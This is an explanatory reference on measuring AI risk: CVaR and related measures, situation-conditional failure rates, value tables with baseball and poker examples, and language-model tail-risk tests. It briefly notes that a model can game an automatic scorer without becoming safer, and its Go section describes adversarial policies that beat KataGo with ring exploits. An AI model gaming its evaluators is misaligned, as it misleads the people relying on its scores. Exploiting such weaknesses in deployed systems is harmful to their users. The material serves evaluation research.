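- The worst-situation mean is the highest conditional mean on the list: the maximum of m(s) over all listed situations s.

For losses that are all either 0 or 1, the conditional mean is just the conditional failure rate.

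An example adapted from *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how VaR and CVaR differ. A system makes a grave error, with a loss of 1, in 4% of cases and a moderate error, with a loss of 0.5, in another 8%. The worst 10% of cases therefore include all the grave errors and three-quarters of the moderate ones. CVaR is (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.7, while VaR is 0.5. If the grave errors became a hundred times worse, CVaR would rise to 40.3 and VaR would stay at 0.5.

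The definition of CVaR above is the one Acerbi and Tasche (2002) use in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, and it includes only as many of the cases tied at the cutoff as it needs. ("Expected shortfall" is another name for CVaR.) Averaging every case at or above the cutoff would include all the moderate errors here and give 0.67, the average of the worst 12%. Acerbi and Tasche found that this method can also break one of the basic rules for a risk measure. Ties are rare in finance when prices vary continuously, but AI evaluators often work with pass-or-fail results, where nearly every case is a tie.

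### Coherence

Mathematicians call a risk measure *coherent* if it satisfies four axioms. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, explain them by imagining an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs:

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of $100 adds $100 to the deposit.
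- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits.

VaR breaks the last rule. Suppose a company runs two delivery robots. One crashes only on ice and the other only in heat, each on 4% of days and at a cost of 1,000. With α at 5%, each robot has a VaR of zero, because it crashes on fewer than 5% of days. The company has a crash on 8% of days, so its VaR is 1,000. An agency that used VaR to set deposits would require none from two separate owners but 1,000 from a single owner of both robots.

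Each robot's CVaR is 0.04 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 800, which makes 1,600 for the two separately, and the company's CVaR is 1,000. (*Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) has an example with the same totals.) CVaR can never break the rule, because each robot's average cost over the company's worst 5% of days can't be higher than its average over its own worst 5% of days. Adding the averages for the two robots gives subadditivity. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

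*A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) sets out a theorem that makes these measures easier to compare. A measure is coherent exactly when it equals the highest mean loss over some set of reweightings of the cases. For the ordinary mean, the set contains only the true frequencies. For CVaR at 5%, it contains every reweighting that gives no case more than 20 times its original weight. For the worst-situation mean, it contains the reweightings that put all the weight on one listed situation, so that measure is coherent too.

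A coherent risk measure can still be unsuitable for a system that matters in few situations. Majumdar and Pavone add a further axiom, law invariance, under which risk depends only on how large the losses are and how often they occur. This axiom makes good sense for a deposit, and CVaR satisfies it. But if crises make up 1% of cases, a system that fails in 1% of cases of every kind has the same CVaR as one that fails in every crisis and in no other case. The worst-situation mean is 1% for the first system and 100% for the second.

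### Given a bad outcome, or given a situation

The word "conditional" has two meanings here, and confusing them leads to bad decisions. CVaR is conditional on a bad outcome, so the evaluator sorts the losses after the fact and averages the worst. A conditional failure rate is conditional on circumstances that someone can recognise beforehand. For example, an official facing a crisis knows that it is a crisis, but doesn't know whether the system's next answer will be among its worst 5%.

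The two systems from the start of this reference, A and B, show how much this matters. With every failure counted as one, their results are:

| Measure (α = 5%) | System A | System B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | 0.30% | 0.52% | A |
| Pooled VaR | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Pooled CVaR | 6.0% | 10.3% | A |
| Mean in crises | 20% | 2% | B |
| VaR in crises | 100% | 0 | B |
| CVaR in crises | 100% | 40% | B |

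A buyer might use CVaR to avoid being misled by an average, but would still choose A. The worst 5% of 100,000 cases is 5,000 cases, which for A include all 299 failures and 4,701 successes. The pooled CVaR is therefore the pooled failure rate multiplied by 20.

Bourigault and colleagues prove that if losses of any kind occur in fewer than a fraction α of cases, CVaR is the mean rescaled, so it ranks systems as the mean does. In their experiments on language models that check answers about financial reports, a sampling method aimed at the tail did no better than one aimed at the mean. Many AI systems fail in well under 5% of cases, so a CVaR at the customary 5% gives no information about them beyond the average.

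Adding severity changes the ranking, but CVaR does not contribute to that change. With the earlier weight of 100 for a crisis failure, the pooled CVaR is 4.02 for A and 0.50 for B. A is about eight times worse, the same ratio as for expected harm per case.

Within crises, CVaR has a different weakness when results are only pass or fail, because every system that fails in at least 5% of crises, including A, scores 100%. The conditional mean is more informative in that case. CVaR becomes useful within a situation when failures differ in severity. Suppose B's crisis failures each do 100 units of harm, and a third system fails in 20% of crises but does only 10 units each time. Both have a mean harm of 2 per crisis, but B's CVaR is 40 and the third system's is 10, so the third system is the better choice for someone who most fears a disaster.

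### The worst share of situations

Li and colleagues combine the two meanings of "conditional". They average the losses within each kind of case to get m(s), then take the CVaR of those averages. The result is the highest mean loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of cases.

For A and B, the worst 5% now consists of the crises, which are 1% of cases, and routine cases, which fill the other 4%. A's figure is (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.001) / 0.05 = 4.1%, and B's is (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.005) / 0.05 = 0.8%. B has the better figure without any severity weights. At α = 1%, the figures are 20% and 2%, the same as the worst-situation mean.

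With this method, the evaluator chooses the features that may matter, such as a patient's age, race and other illnesses, and doesn't need a short list or a guess about which combination is worst. But the evaluator can't observe m(s) for a rare combination, only single losses. Li and colleagues therefore fit a model on one part of the data to predict the loss from the features, then average the highest predicted losses on the other part, correcting for the model's errors. The method can still miss a failure that depends on a feature the evaluator left out.

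Machine-learning researchers sometimes use the CVaR of individual cases when they don't know the groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that when α is close to the size of the smallest group, this CVaR is an upper bound on the loss in the worst group. For A and B with α at 1%, the bounds are 29.9% and 51.5%. Both bounds hold, since the true crisis rates are 20% and 2%, but they put the two systems in the wrong order.

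### When a crisis changes the assessment

All these figures assess risk from a single moment, but people reassess it as they learn more. A *dynamic risk measure* is a sequence of measures, one for each stage, that use the information available by then. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows that the obvious way to build one, applying the same CVaR again at each stage, can lead a planner to abandon its own plan.

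Their example is an abstract choice between left and right, but it fits a crisis well. On 90% of occasions no crisis arises, and the outcome is worth 2, where higher is better. On the other 10%, the system can play safe and get 0 for certain, or gamble and get 1 with 90% probability or −2 with 10% probability. The planner judges each choice by the average of the worst 10% of outcomes.

| Average of the worst 10% | Plan to gamble | Plan to play safe |
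|---|---|---|
| Assessed at the start | 0.7 | 0 |
| Assessed once the crisis has begun | −2 | 0 |

At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes is the whole crisis, so the measure averages the gamble's good and bad results, giving 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. Once the crisis has begun, the worst 10% contains only the −2. A committee that approved the plan to gamble at the start would therefore reject it once the crisis began, using the same measure and the same facts.

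A dynamic risk measure is *time-consistent* if an option that is no riskier than another in every possible state tomorrow is also no riskier today. According to *Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015), most coherent measures seem to lack this property.

Chow and Pavone give an example in which the planner's preference is certain to reverse. Two independent events have the same probability, either 0.4 or 0.6. The planner doesn't know which, and assumes whichever gives the higher expected cost. The cost is 100 if exactly one event happens. At the start, the expected cost is 48 under either probability, so the planner prefers the gamble to a certain cost of 50. Once the planner learns whether the first event happened, the worst-case expected cost is 60 regardless of the outcome, and the planner would rather have paid the 50. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic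 risk measures* (2016) includes a weaker requirement, rejection consistency, which rules out accepting a risk today that one is sure to reject tomorrow. A planner who accepts only risks with a worst-case expected cost of at most 50 violates this requirement too, by accepting the gamble at 48 when it is sure to be rejected at 60.

Gagne and Dayan compare two remedies. In one, the planner commits to the assessment made at the start, which means changing α as events unfold. In their example, α rises from 10% to 100% when the crisis arrives, because the crisis is the entire worst 10%. From then on, the planner judges the gamble by its plain average. This is consistent, but a system built to avoid risk would stop avoiding it when the crisis began.

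The other remedy is to work backwards, applying CVaR to the last stage, then to the resulting values at the stage before, and so on. A planner that uses this nested measure chooses the safe option in the crisis and plans to do so from the start. Chow and Pavone report a proof that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form. The drawback is that caution compounds, so taking the worst 10% at each of three stages can amount to looking at only the worst one case in 1,000. In a longer version of Gagne and Dayan's example, the nested planner accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

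If people consult a system only after a crisis has begun, its evaluator should measure risk from that point, because a figure calculated from the start of the year mostly reflects the chance that no crisis will happen. Limits that apply separately in every state are based on the same reasoning.

### Testing language models with CVaR

The most direct application to language models is *SHARP*, short for Social Harm Analysis via Risk Profiles (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026). *SHARP* gave 11 models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts, in categories fixed in advance. Three language models scored each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, without knowing which model had written it. *SHARP* combined the scores into a "log-risk" and took its CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45. The table gives six of the 11 models. Its last column, calculated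 from the other two, is the share of each model's total log-risk that comes from its worst 5% of prompts.

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR (worst 5%) | Share of total from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.74 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

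Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages hide the worst behaviour, and that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. Their results for the 11 models support this only weakly. The models rank in the same order by mean and by CVaR, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are close on both measures, swap places. No two models with similar means have CVaRs that differ by a factor of two.

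The last column suggests that this happens because more of a safer model's average comes from its few worst responses, which brings the average closer to measuring the tail. This is a milder form of the result Bourigault and colleagues proved. SHARP's prompts are also all sensitive, so the test has no split comparable to the one between routine work and crises that separates A from B.

There are other reasons to treat these results with caution. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score. A refusal can lower a model's measured harm. Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as meaningful only for ranking responses, but CVaR averages the sizes of losses. A different scale that stretched or compressed the worst scores would change the CVaRs and perhaps their order.

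SHARP takes one response to each prompt, so its worst 5% is a set of prompts. When given the same prompt repeatedly, a model can also occasionally give a harmful response, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that current safety evaluations mostly ignore this. An evaluator who reports "the worst 5%" needs to specify whether it refers to prompts, to responses to a given prompt, or to both together. For someone asking one question in a crisis, the relevant tail is the worst responses the model might give to that question.

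### Training and filtering with CVaR

Developers can also train a model to improve its CVaR. Training on human feedback usually maximises the average reward, and some versions add a limit on average harmfulness. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that averaging can let very good responses offset very bad ones. They trained two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, gradually concentrating on the prompts with the worst results. The GPT-2 versions were better than ordinarily trained ones at completing film reviews positively and online comments politely. They did better across the range of prompts, and most clearly on the riskiest.

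Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, tested how much the choice of α matters in training. They trained small models, mainly Pythia-70M, for a fixed α, and compared them with a single model whose α the user can set. Here α refers to the worst responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. On a test of harmlessness, where higher is better, the results were:

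| Trained for | Score on worst 20% of responses | Score on worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |
| A separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 |

The model trained for the worst 10% did well on both measures, while the one trained for the worst 90% did much worse in the tail, so caution did not reduce performance on this test. It may have reduced performance on film reviews, where the cautious model scored 0.79 on the worst 80% of responses and the adjustable one scored 0.90, but scores there varied by about 0.2 between training runs. An automatic scorer produced all these figures, and a model can learn to get higher scores without becoming safer.

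Filtering leaves the model unchanged. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, generate several responses to a prompt, score them with an automatic toxicity detector and discard those above a threshold. They use a sample of human ratings to choose the loosest threshold that keeps an upper confidence bound on the CVaR under a stated limit. With a large enough sample, the CVaR stays under that limit at the chosen confidence level, even if the detector often disagrees with human raters.

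The guarantee covers the population of prompts the sample was drawn from. If that population is everyday traffic, the guarantee provides very little assurance about conversations with suicidal users, which are a tiny part of that traffic. When every response fails the filter, the system declines to answer, and the method scores this as zero harm. But a refusal may harm a person in danger, so an evaluator would have to assign refusals their own loss in that situation.

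### The choice of tail fraction

The standard objection to CVaR is that the mathematics doesn't determine whether to use the worst 10%, 5% or 1%. Liu and colleagues concede that no single level is likely to suit every application, so they made theirs adjustable.

The choice of tail fraction α sometimes makes little difference to CVaR results. The SHARP rankings were highly stable whether the tail was 10%, 5% or 2.5%. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR changes smoothly with α, so 5% and 4.9% can't give wildly different answers, as they can with VaR. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) describes a wider class of measures that average over all tail fractions, with more weight on the worst losses. These measures remove the cutoff, but someone still has to choose the weights.

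Li and colleagues give the most practical answers. An evaluator can set α to the size of the smallest group that must be protected. They used 5% for the warfarin data because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the total. Alternatively, the evaluator can fix the highest acceptable loss and report the smallest subpopulation size at which the system stays within that limit. With a limit of 2%, this size is about 10.5% for A, so smaller groups may face a failure rate above 2%. B stays within the limit at every size.

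For A and B, what the evaluator averages matters far more than the fraction α. With equal severities, no value of α makes the pooled CVaR of individual cases lower for B than for A. If the evaluator first averages within routine cases and within crises, B has the lower CVaR at every α below 46%.

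## Tables that give a value to each situation

A *value table* gives the expected outcome from each situation onwards. An evaluator can use it to estimate how much an early decision contributed to an outcome hours later, and whether the people the system replaced would have done better from the same position. Failure rates and CVaR, which describe how often and how badly a system fails in a given situation, don't show either.

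The table needs a baseline, which is what would happen without the system. For a situation s and an action a, it then contains some or all of these:

- The state value V(s) is the average final outcome if the baseline handles everything from s onwards.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the average final outcome if someone takes action a in s and the baseline handles everything after that.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better the action is than what the baseline would do there.

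If the table lists losses, where lower is better, the sign flips and an action's advantage is the loss it avoids.

### Working backwards from the final outcome

In an invented hospital ward, staff see patients with a fever in the evening and either watch them or start antibiotics. By midnight each patient has settled, reacted badly to the drug or gone into shock. The final outcome is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not, so every value in the table is a chance of survival.

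The calculation starts with the midnight values. All settled patients survive, as do 90% of those with a drug reaction. Staff can move a patient in shock to intensive care, where 60% survive, or keep them on the ward, where 40% do. The baseline is to move them, so shock has a value of 60%. Each evening value is then an average of the midnight values, weighted by how likely each midnight situation is after the action.

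| Evening situation | Action | Settled | Reaction | Shock | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever only | Watch (baseline) | 99% | 0% | 1% | 99.6% | 0 |
| Fever only | Antibiotics | 95% | 5% | 0% | 99.5% | −0.1 points |
| Fever and low blood pressure | Watch (baseline) | 70% | 0% | 30% | 88.0% | 0 |
| Fever and low blood pressure | Antibiotics | 85% | 5% | 10% | 95.5% | +7.5 points |

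Watching a patient with low blood pressure, for example, gives a survival rate of 0.70 × 100% + 0.30 × 60% = 88%. A system that recommended antibiotics for everyone would cause one extra death per 1,000 patients with only a fever and prevent 75 deaths per 1,000 patients who also have low blood pressure. A table with more stages needs more calculations of the same kind.

### Separating a good decision from luck

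Suppose the system recommends antibiotics for a patient with low blood pressure, who reacts to the drug and dies. On the next ward, a doctor watches a similar patient, who settles. Judged by outcomes, the doctor did better. Judged by the table, the system's decision was 7.5 points better than the doctor's. The history of the patient who died breaks down like this:

88 + 7.5 − 5.5 − 90 = 0

The patient began the evening with an 88% chance of survival under the baseline. The decision raised it to 95.5%, the reaction lowered it to 90%, and it fell to zero when the patient died. Only the 7.5-point increase reflects the decision. The two later changes are luck, which averages out to zero over many patients if the probabilities in the table are right.

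An evaluator who counted only deaths would need about 200 patients with low blood pressure in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. With the table, the evaluator can score a single decision immediately, but the score's accuracy depends on the values in the table.

### The performance difference lemma

A *policy* is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result that connects the advantages of single decisions to the total effect of changing policy. For a process with a fixed number of steps, it is:

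outcome under the new policy − outcome under the baseline = sum over all steps of the average advantage of the new policy's actions

The advantages come from the baseline's value table, but the averages are over the situations that arise under the new policy. Kakade and Langford stated the result for an endless process in which each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. The right-hand side is then the average advantage divided by 1 − γ. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) notes that versions for a fixed number of steps are now common.

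The proof is short. Follow one case under the new policy, and let r be the reward at a step, if there is one. At each step, write down

r + V(next situation) − V(present situation)

and add these up. Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Since the value after the end is zero, what remains is the total reward minus the baseline value of the starting situation. On average, r + V(next situation) is the action value Q, so each term is on average the advantage of the action taken. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a proof along these lines.

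Now suppose that the use rule calls on a system in a few situations and leaves the rest to the baseline. The baseline has no advantage over itself, so its steps drop out of the sum:

change in total outcome = sum over situations where the system acts of (number of times the situation arises × the system's average advantage there)

How well the system would do in any other situation has no effect on the total, although a pooled average includes it.

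### A system that is worse in 99% of cases

An office handles 10,000 cases a year. The figures are losses, so lower is better.

| | Routine | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,900 | 100 |
| Loss per case, baseline | 0.01 | 10 |
| Loss per case, system | 0.02 | 6 |
| System's advantage per case | −0.01 | +4 |
| System's total advantage | −99 | +400 |

The baseline's total loss is 99 + 1,000 = 1,099. With the system everywhere, it is 198 + 600 = 798. With the system only in crises, it is 99 + 600 = 699.

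An evaluator who compared the two on typical work would find the system twice as bad and might reject it. One who compared average losses would find it 27% better and might use it everywhere, which would add 99 in losses compared with using it only in crises. If the office restricts it to crises, a developer would not help this customer by halving the system's routine losses, but would prevent another 100 in losses by reducing its crisis loss from 6 to 5.

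The restricted rule works only if staff can recognise a crisis. Suppose they recognise 80 of the 100 crises and mistake 500 routine cases for crises. The saving is 80 × 4 − 500 × 0.01 = 315, only slightly more than the 301 from using the system everywhere. If they recognised fewer than 77 crises, with the same number of false alarms, the office would do better to use the system everywhere.

The number of crises can also change with the policy. Suppose the system's clumsier routine work led to 50 extra crises a year. Using it everywhere would then give a total of 198 + 150 × 6 = 1,098, almost the same as the baseline's 1,099. Old records would contain only 100 crises, so they would not show the increase. Kakade and Langford call this a mismatch of measures, because the records contain the situations that the old policy produced.

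They also found that average performance is a poor guide for a system that is still learning. In their two-state example, a learner that follows its average reward visits one state less and less, from one step in five to as few as one in ten million. Its progress stalls because it gets almost no experience in that state. They propose starting some runs in chosen states, even ones the learner would rarely reach. Evaluators can likewise start tests in the middle of a crisis.

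### Baseball's run expectancy tables

Baseball analysts have probably used value tables in public for longer than anyone else. A team bats until three of its players are out, so a situation can have zero, one or two outs. Runners can occupy the three bases in eight ways, which makes 24 situations. The table gives each situation's *run expectancy*, the average number of runs the team scores from then until its turn at bat ends. *An Investigation of Strategies in Baseball*, an early paper in the journal *Operations Research*, used a table of this kind to work out when tactics such as stealing a base were advisable for average players.

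FanGraphs' *The Run Expectancy Matrix, Reloaded for the 2020s* (2025) calculates the values from records of every play. In its table for early 2025, a team with a runner on second base and one out can expect 0.67 more runs. If the runner steals third base, the figure rises to 0.86, a gain of 0.19. If the runner is caught, it falls to 0.10, a loss of 0.57. Trying to steal third is therefore worthwhile if it succeeds more than 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.19) = 75% of the time.

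A reader's comment under the article warns against applying such a threshold to an average. Suppose the threshold is 70% and a team makes four attempts, with chances of success of 85%, 80%, 75% and 50%. The average is 72.5%, which is above the threshold, but the last attempt was a mistake. The table should therefore be used to judge each decision in its own situation.

### Leverage index and relief pitchers

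Runs matter more at some times than others, so analysts also build tables of *win expectancy*, the chance of winning from each combination of inning, score, runners and outs. Tangotiger computed one in *Win Expectancy* by working recursively through every state of the game, using a run expectancy table.

*Leverage index* measures how much is at stake in a situation. It is the average size of the change in win expectancy (a team's chance of winning) on the next play, divided by the same average over all plays. The Hardball Times' *Crucial Situations* gives a simplified example from the ninth and last regular inning. The home team leads by three runs and has an 84.1% chance of winning, but its opponents have two runners on base and nobody out. If the next batter is out, which happens 67% of the time, the home team's chance rises by 6.9 points. Otherwise the batter hits a single, and the chance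 falls by 14.0 points. The average change is 0.67 × 6.9 + 0.33 × 14.0 = 9.2 points. The average for all plays is 3.46 points, so the leverage index is 2.7.

Leverage can change quickly. In one half-inning in 2003, when the Chicago Cubs lost a three-run lead, it rose from 0.59 to 5.18 within six plays and fell to 0.08 by the end. Only about 20% of plays have a leverage above 1.5, according to Baseball Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats*.

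Leverage also shows roughly how much more a player's skill matters than usual. In the ninth-inning example, a great hitter who normally adds 0.010 wins per at bat would add 0.029, and a poor one who normally loses 0.005 would lose 0.015, both about three times the usual amount. An evaluator can't assume that an AI system's effects scale the same way, because its skill may change with the stakes, as GPT-5.2's restraint did under a deadline in Payne's simulation.

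Relief pitchers, who replace the starting pitcher during a game, are baseball's closest equivalent to a system used only in high-stakes situations. The best of them, the closers, pitch few innings but enter when a game is close and nearly over. Baseball Reference's *Pitcher WAR Calculations and Details* explains that without an adjustment for leverage, most average starters would look more valuable than the great closer Mariano Rivera in his best seasons. Managers deliberately choose which relievers pitch in these situations. FanGraphs' *We Provide Leverage* describes two relievers on the same team who entered games at average leverages of 2.16 and 0.72.

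Baseball Reference uses the leverage at the moment a pitcher enters the game. Otherwise, a bad pitcher could raise his own leverage by filling the bases and then getting out of the trouble he had caused. Evaluators of AI systems should likewise classify each case by the situation when the system takes over. If they don't, a system that turns routine cases into crises and resolves some of them will look like a specialist in crises.

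The baseline matters just as much. If a team loses its closer, its second-best reliever takes over the tense innings, and a newcomer from the minor leagues pitches the unimportant ones. To allow for this, Baseball Reference averages a reliever's leverage with 1, which halves any excess over 1.

The Hardball Times' *Win Probability Added Above Replacement* shows that this choice can reverse a ranking. Measured by changes in win expectancy, the closer Zach Britton added 6.1 wins in 67 innings in 2016, and the starter Jon Lester added 4.6 in 202 innings. Halving the excess in Britton's leverage lowers his figure to 4.8. Lester gains 2.2 wins because a team that lost him would have to use a much worse starter, while replacement relievers are about average. Lester then leads 6.8 to 4.8. A reader objected that halving is arbitrary, and the author agreed that it is imprecise.

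Hospitals face the same question about a sepsis alert. If nurses would watch the sickest patients more closely without the alert, comparing it with no monitoring overstates its benefit to those patients.

### Removing luck from poker results

In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance because luck dominates single hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) used a value table to remove much of that luck from the results.

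Each time chance deals a card, AIVAT adds a correction to the final result:

correction = average table value of everything that could have happened − table value of what did happen

Suppose a player is equally likely to get a strong hand, which the table values at +10 chips, or a weak one, valued at −10. The correction is −10 after a strong hand and +10 after a weak one, so the player gets no credit for good cards. AIVAT applies the same correction to the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows, because good poker players choose partly at random. It also averages over the hidden cards this player could have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way.

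The corrections average zero even if the table is wrong. If the table gave the strong hand a value of +30, the average would be +10 and the corrections would be −20 and +20. The final estimate would still be right on average, but in this example the corrected results would vary as much as the original ones. A bad table therefore makes AIVAT less useful but doesn't bias the result, and a player can't improve their score by exploiting the table's mistakes.

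Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a program played itself:

| Estimate based on | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 25.96 | |
| Correction for cards dealt | 21.29 | 18% |
| The same, plus averaging over hidden cards and some final actions | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 69% |

The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT's reduction in standard deviation cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten. With the same reduction, Claudico's 80,000 hands would have been as informative as about 800,000 hands without it.

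The table they used was crude. In a much smaller game with a nearly perfect table and both strategies known, AIVAT removed 99.9% of the standard deviation. When one player called or raised at random, so that the table no longer fitted the play well, AIVAT removed between 48% and 75%. It did even better in tests of the program DeepStack, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists those tests among the landmark uses of AIVAT, along with a match between the program Pluribus and five humans.

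Poker is unusually well suited to correcting for luck because the odds of each card are known. Correcting for a patient's luck could introduce bias, since nobody knows the patient's exact chance of going into shock. But an evaluator can correct for a language model's randomness by running the same prompt many times and averaging the table values of its answers. This could matter a good deal in crisis tests, where models often answer the same prompt differently.

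### Optimal on average, arbitrary where it never goes

AIVAT makes an average more precise, but it gives no information about situations that no hand reached. These situations have a weight of zero in the performance difference lemma, so a policy can have the best possible average and still do something absurd in one of them.

Game theorists found this problem in the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose a country vows to answer any incursion by its neighbour with a war worth −10 to each side. If the neighbour stays out, the country gets 2 and the neighbour gets 1. If the neighbour enters and the country gives way, the country gets 1 and the neighbour gets 2. The country's vow and the neighbour's decision to stay out form a Nash equilibrium. The neighbour would lose by entering, and the country would gain nothing from a different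 plan, because the neighbour never enters. If a patrol then crosses the border by mistake, the country starts a war worth −10 when it could have given way and got 1.

Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter requirement in 1965. In a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, the strategies must form an equilibrium from every position onwards, including positions that the players never expect to reach. The vow fails this requirement because war is a bad choice once an incursion has happened. In a finite game where everyone sees all earlier moves, strategies are subgame perfect if there is no position where a player could gain by changing only the action taken there. In a value table, such a gain appears as an action with a positive advantage over the planned one.

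A leader might still prefer the vow. If it keeps the neighbour out, the country gets 2 instead of 1, and a mistaken incursion once in 1,000 occasions would lower the average by only 0.011. But this argument works only for a threat that others know about, so it doesn't apply to an AI system's undiscovered behaviour in a crisis, which deters nobody.

A related problem affects poker programs that recalculate their strategy for the rest of a hand as they play. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) proves that some equilibria can leave the program more exploitable in the full game than others, even though all of them are correct solutions for the rest of the hand.

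### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

The best-known practical example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and became far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This opponent won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, well above what KataGo needs to be superhuman. A later version could win even when KataGo searched ten million.

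Amateurs could beat the opponent at Go, but it beat KataGo by leading it to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo rated as safe until it was too late to save them. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several top programs.

KataGo never had a perfect strategy, so this isn't strictly a failure of subgame perfection, but the weakness is similar. KataGo was trained to play well in positions that arise when it plays itself, and such rings were presumably too rare in those games to matter. Its win rate against ordinary opponents did not reveal the weakness. Once an opponent had a reason to create the ring, it appeared in game after game. A situation's rarity in ordinary use is therefore little reassurance if somebody can gain by causing it.

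In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions, later raising this to a few tenths of a percent. This is much the same remedy as Kakade and Langford's, and the resulting programs defended well against the original attack. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against these programs and against two other defences. One defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type had caused the weakness.

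| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with many stones open to capture | 81% | 512 |
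| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did help. The first attack's success rate in the table fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, and the fourth's fell from 81% to 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only equally strong opponents may never explore such positions. The newest version they tested dates from May 2024, so later ones may do better.

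The different rings are about equally easy for a human player to defend against, but the programs did not apply what they had learned about one ring to the others. An evaluator who confirms that a developer has fixed a reported failure in one crisis should therefore test variants of that crisis before concluding that the weakness is gone.

### How value tables go wrong

The ward's table assumes that a patient in shock will go to intensive care. When intensive care is full, the patient stays on the ward and the value of shock falls from 60% to 40%. The advantage of antibiotics for patients with only a fever then changes from −0.1 to +0.1 points, so the better decision in the evening depends on what will happen at midnight. Likewise, an action that helps only with proper follow-up will score poorly if the table assumes that the baseline takes over afterwards and does not provide it.

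Defining situations too broadly causes another kind of error. Major League Baseball's tables, in Baseball Savant's *game strategy explorer*, ignore who is playing, so a weak batter and a star have the same run expectancy. On the ward, suppose that 5% of the patients with only a fever have a weakened immune system, and that 10.5% of them go into shock without treatment, compared with 0.5% of the others. The average is still 1%, as in the table. But antibiotics have an advantage of +3.7 points for the patients with weakened immunity and −0.3 points for the rest, while the table gives −0.1 for both groups.

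Tables also contain plain errors. The break-even success rate for stealing third base is 75% with FanGraphs' values for early 2025, but about 69% with its averages for 2021 to 2024. A runner with a 72% chance of success should steal according to the older table but not the newer one, and much of the difference may be noise from a part-season. Anyone who chooses the action with the highest value will tend to pick actions whose values are too high. Kakade and Langford show that if no state value is wrong by more than ε, acting on the table can make the outcome worse than the original policy's by at most 2γε / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 0.18, and it grows as later steps count for more.

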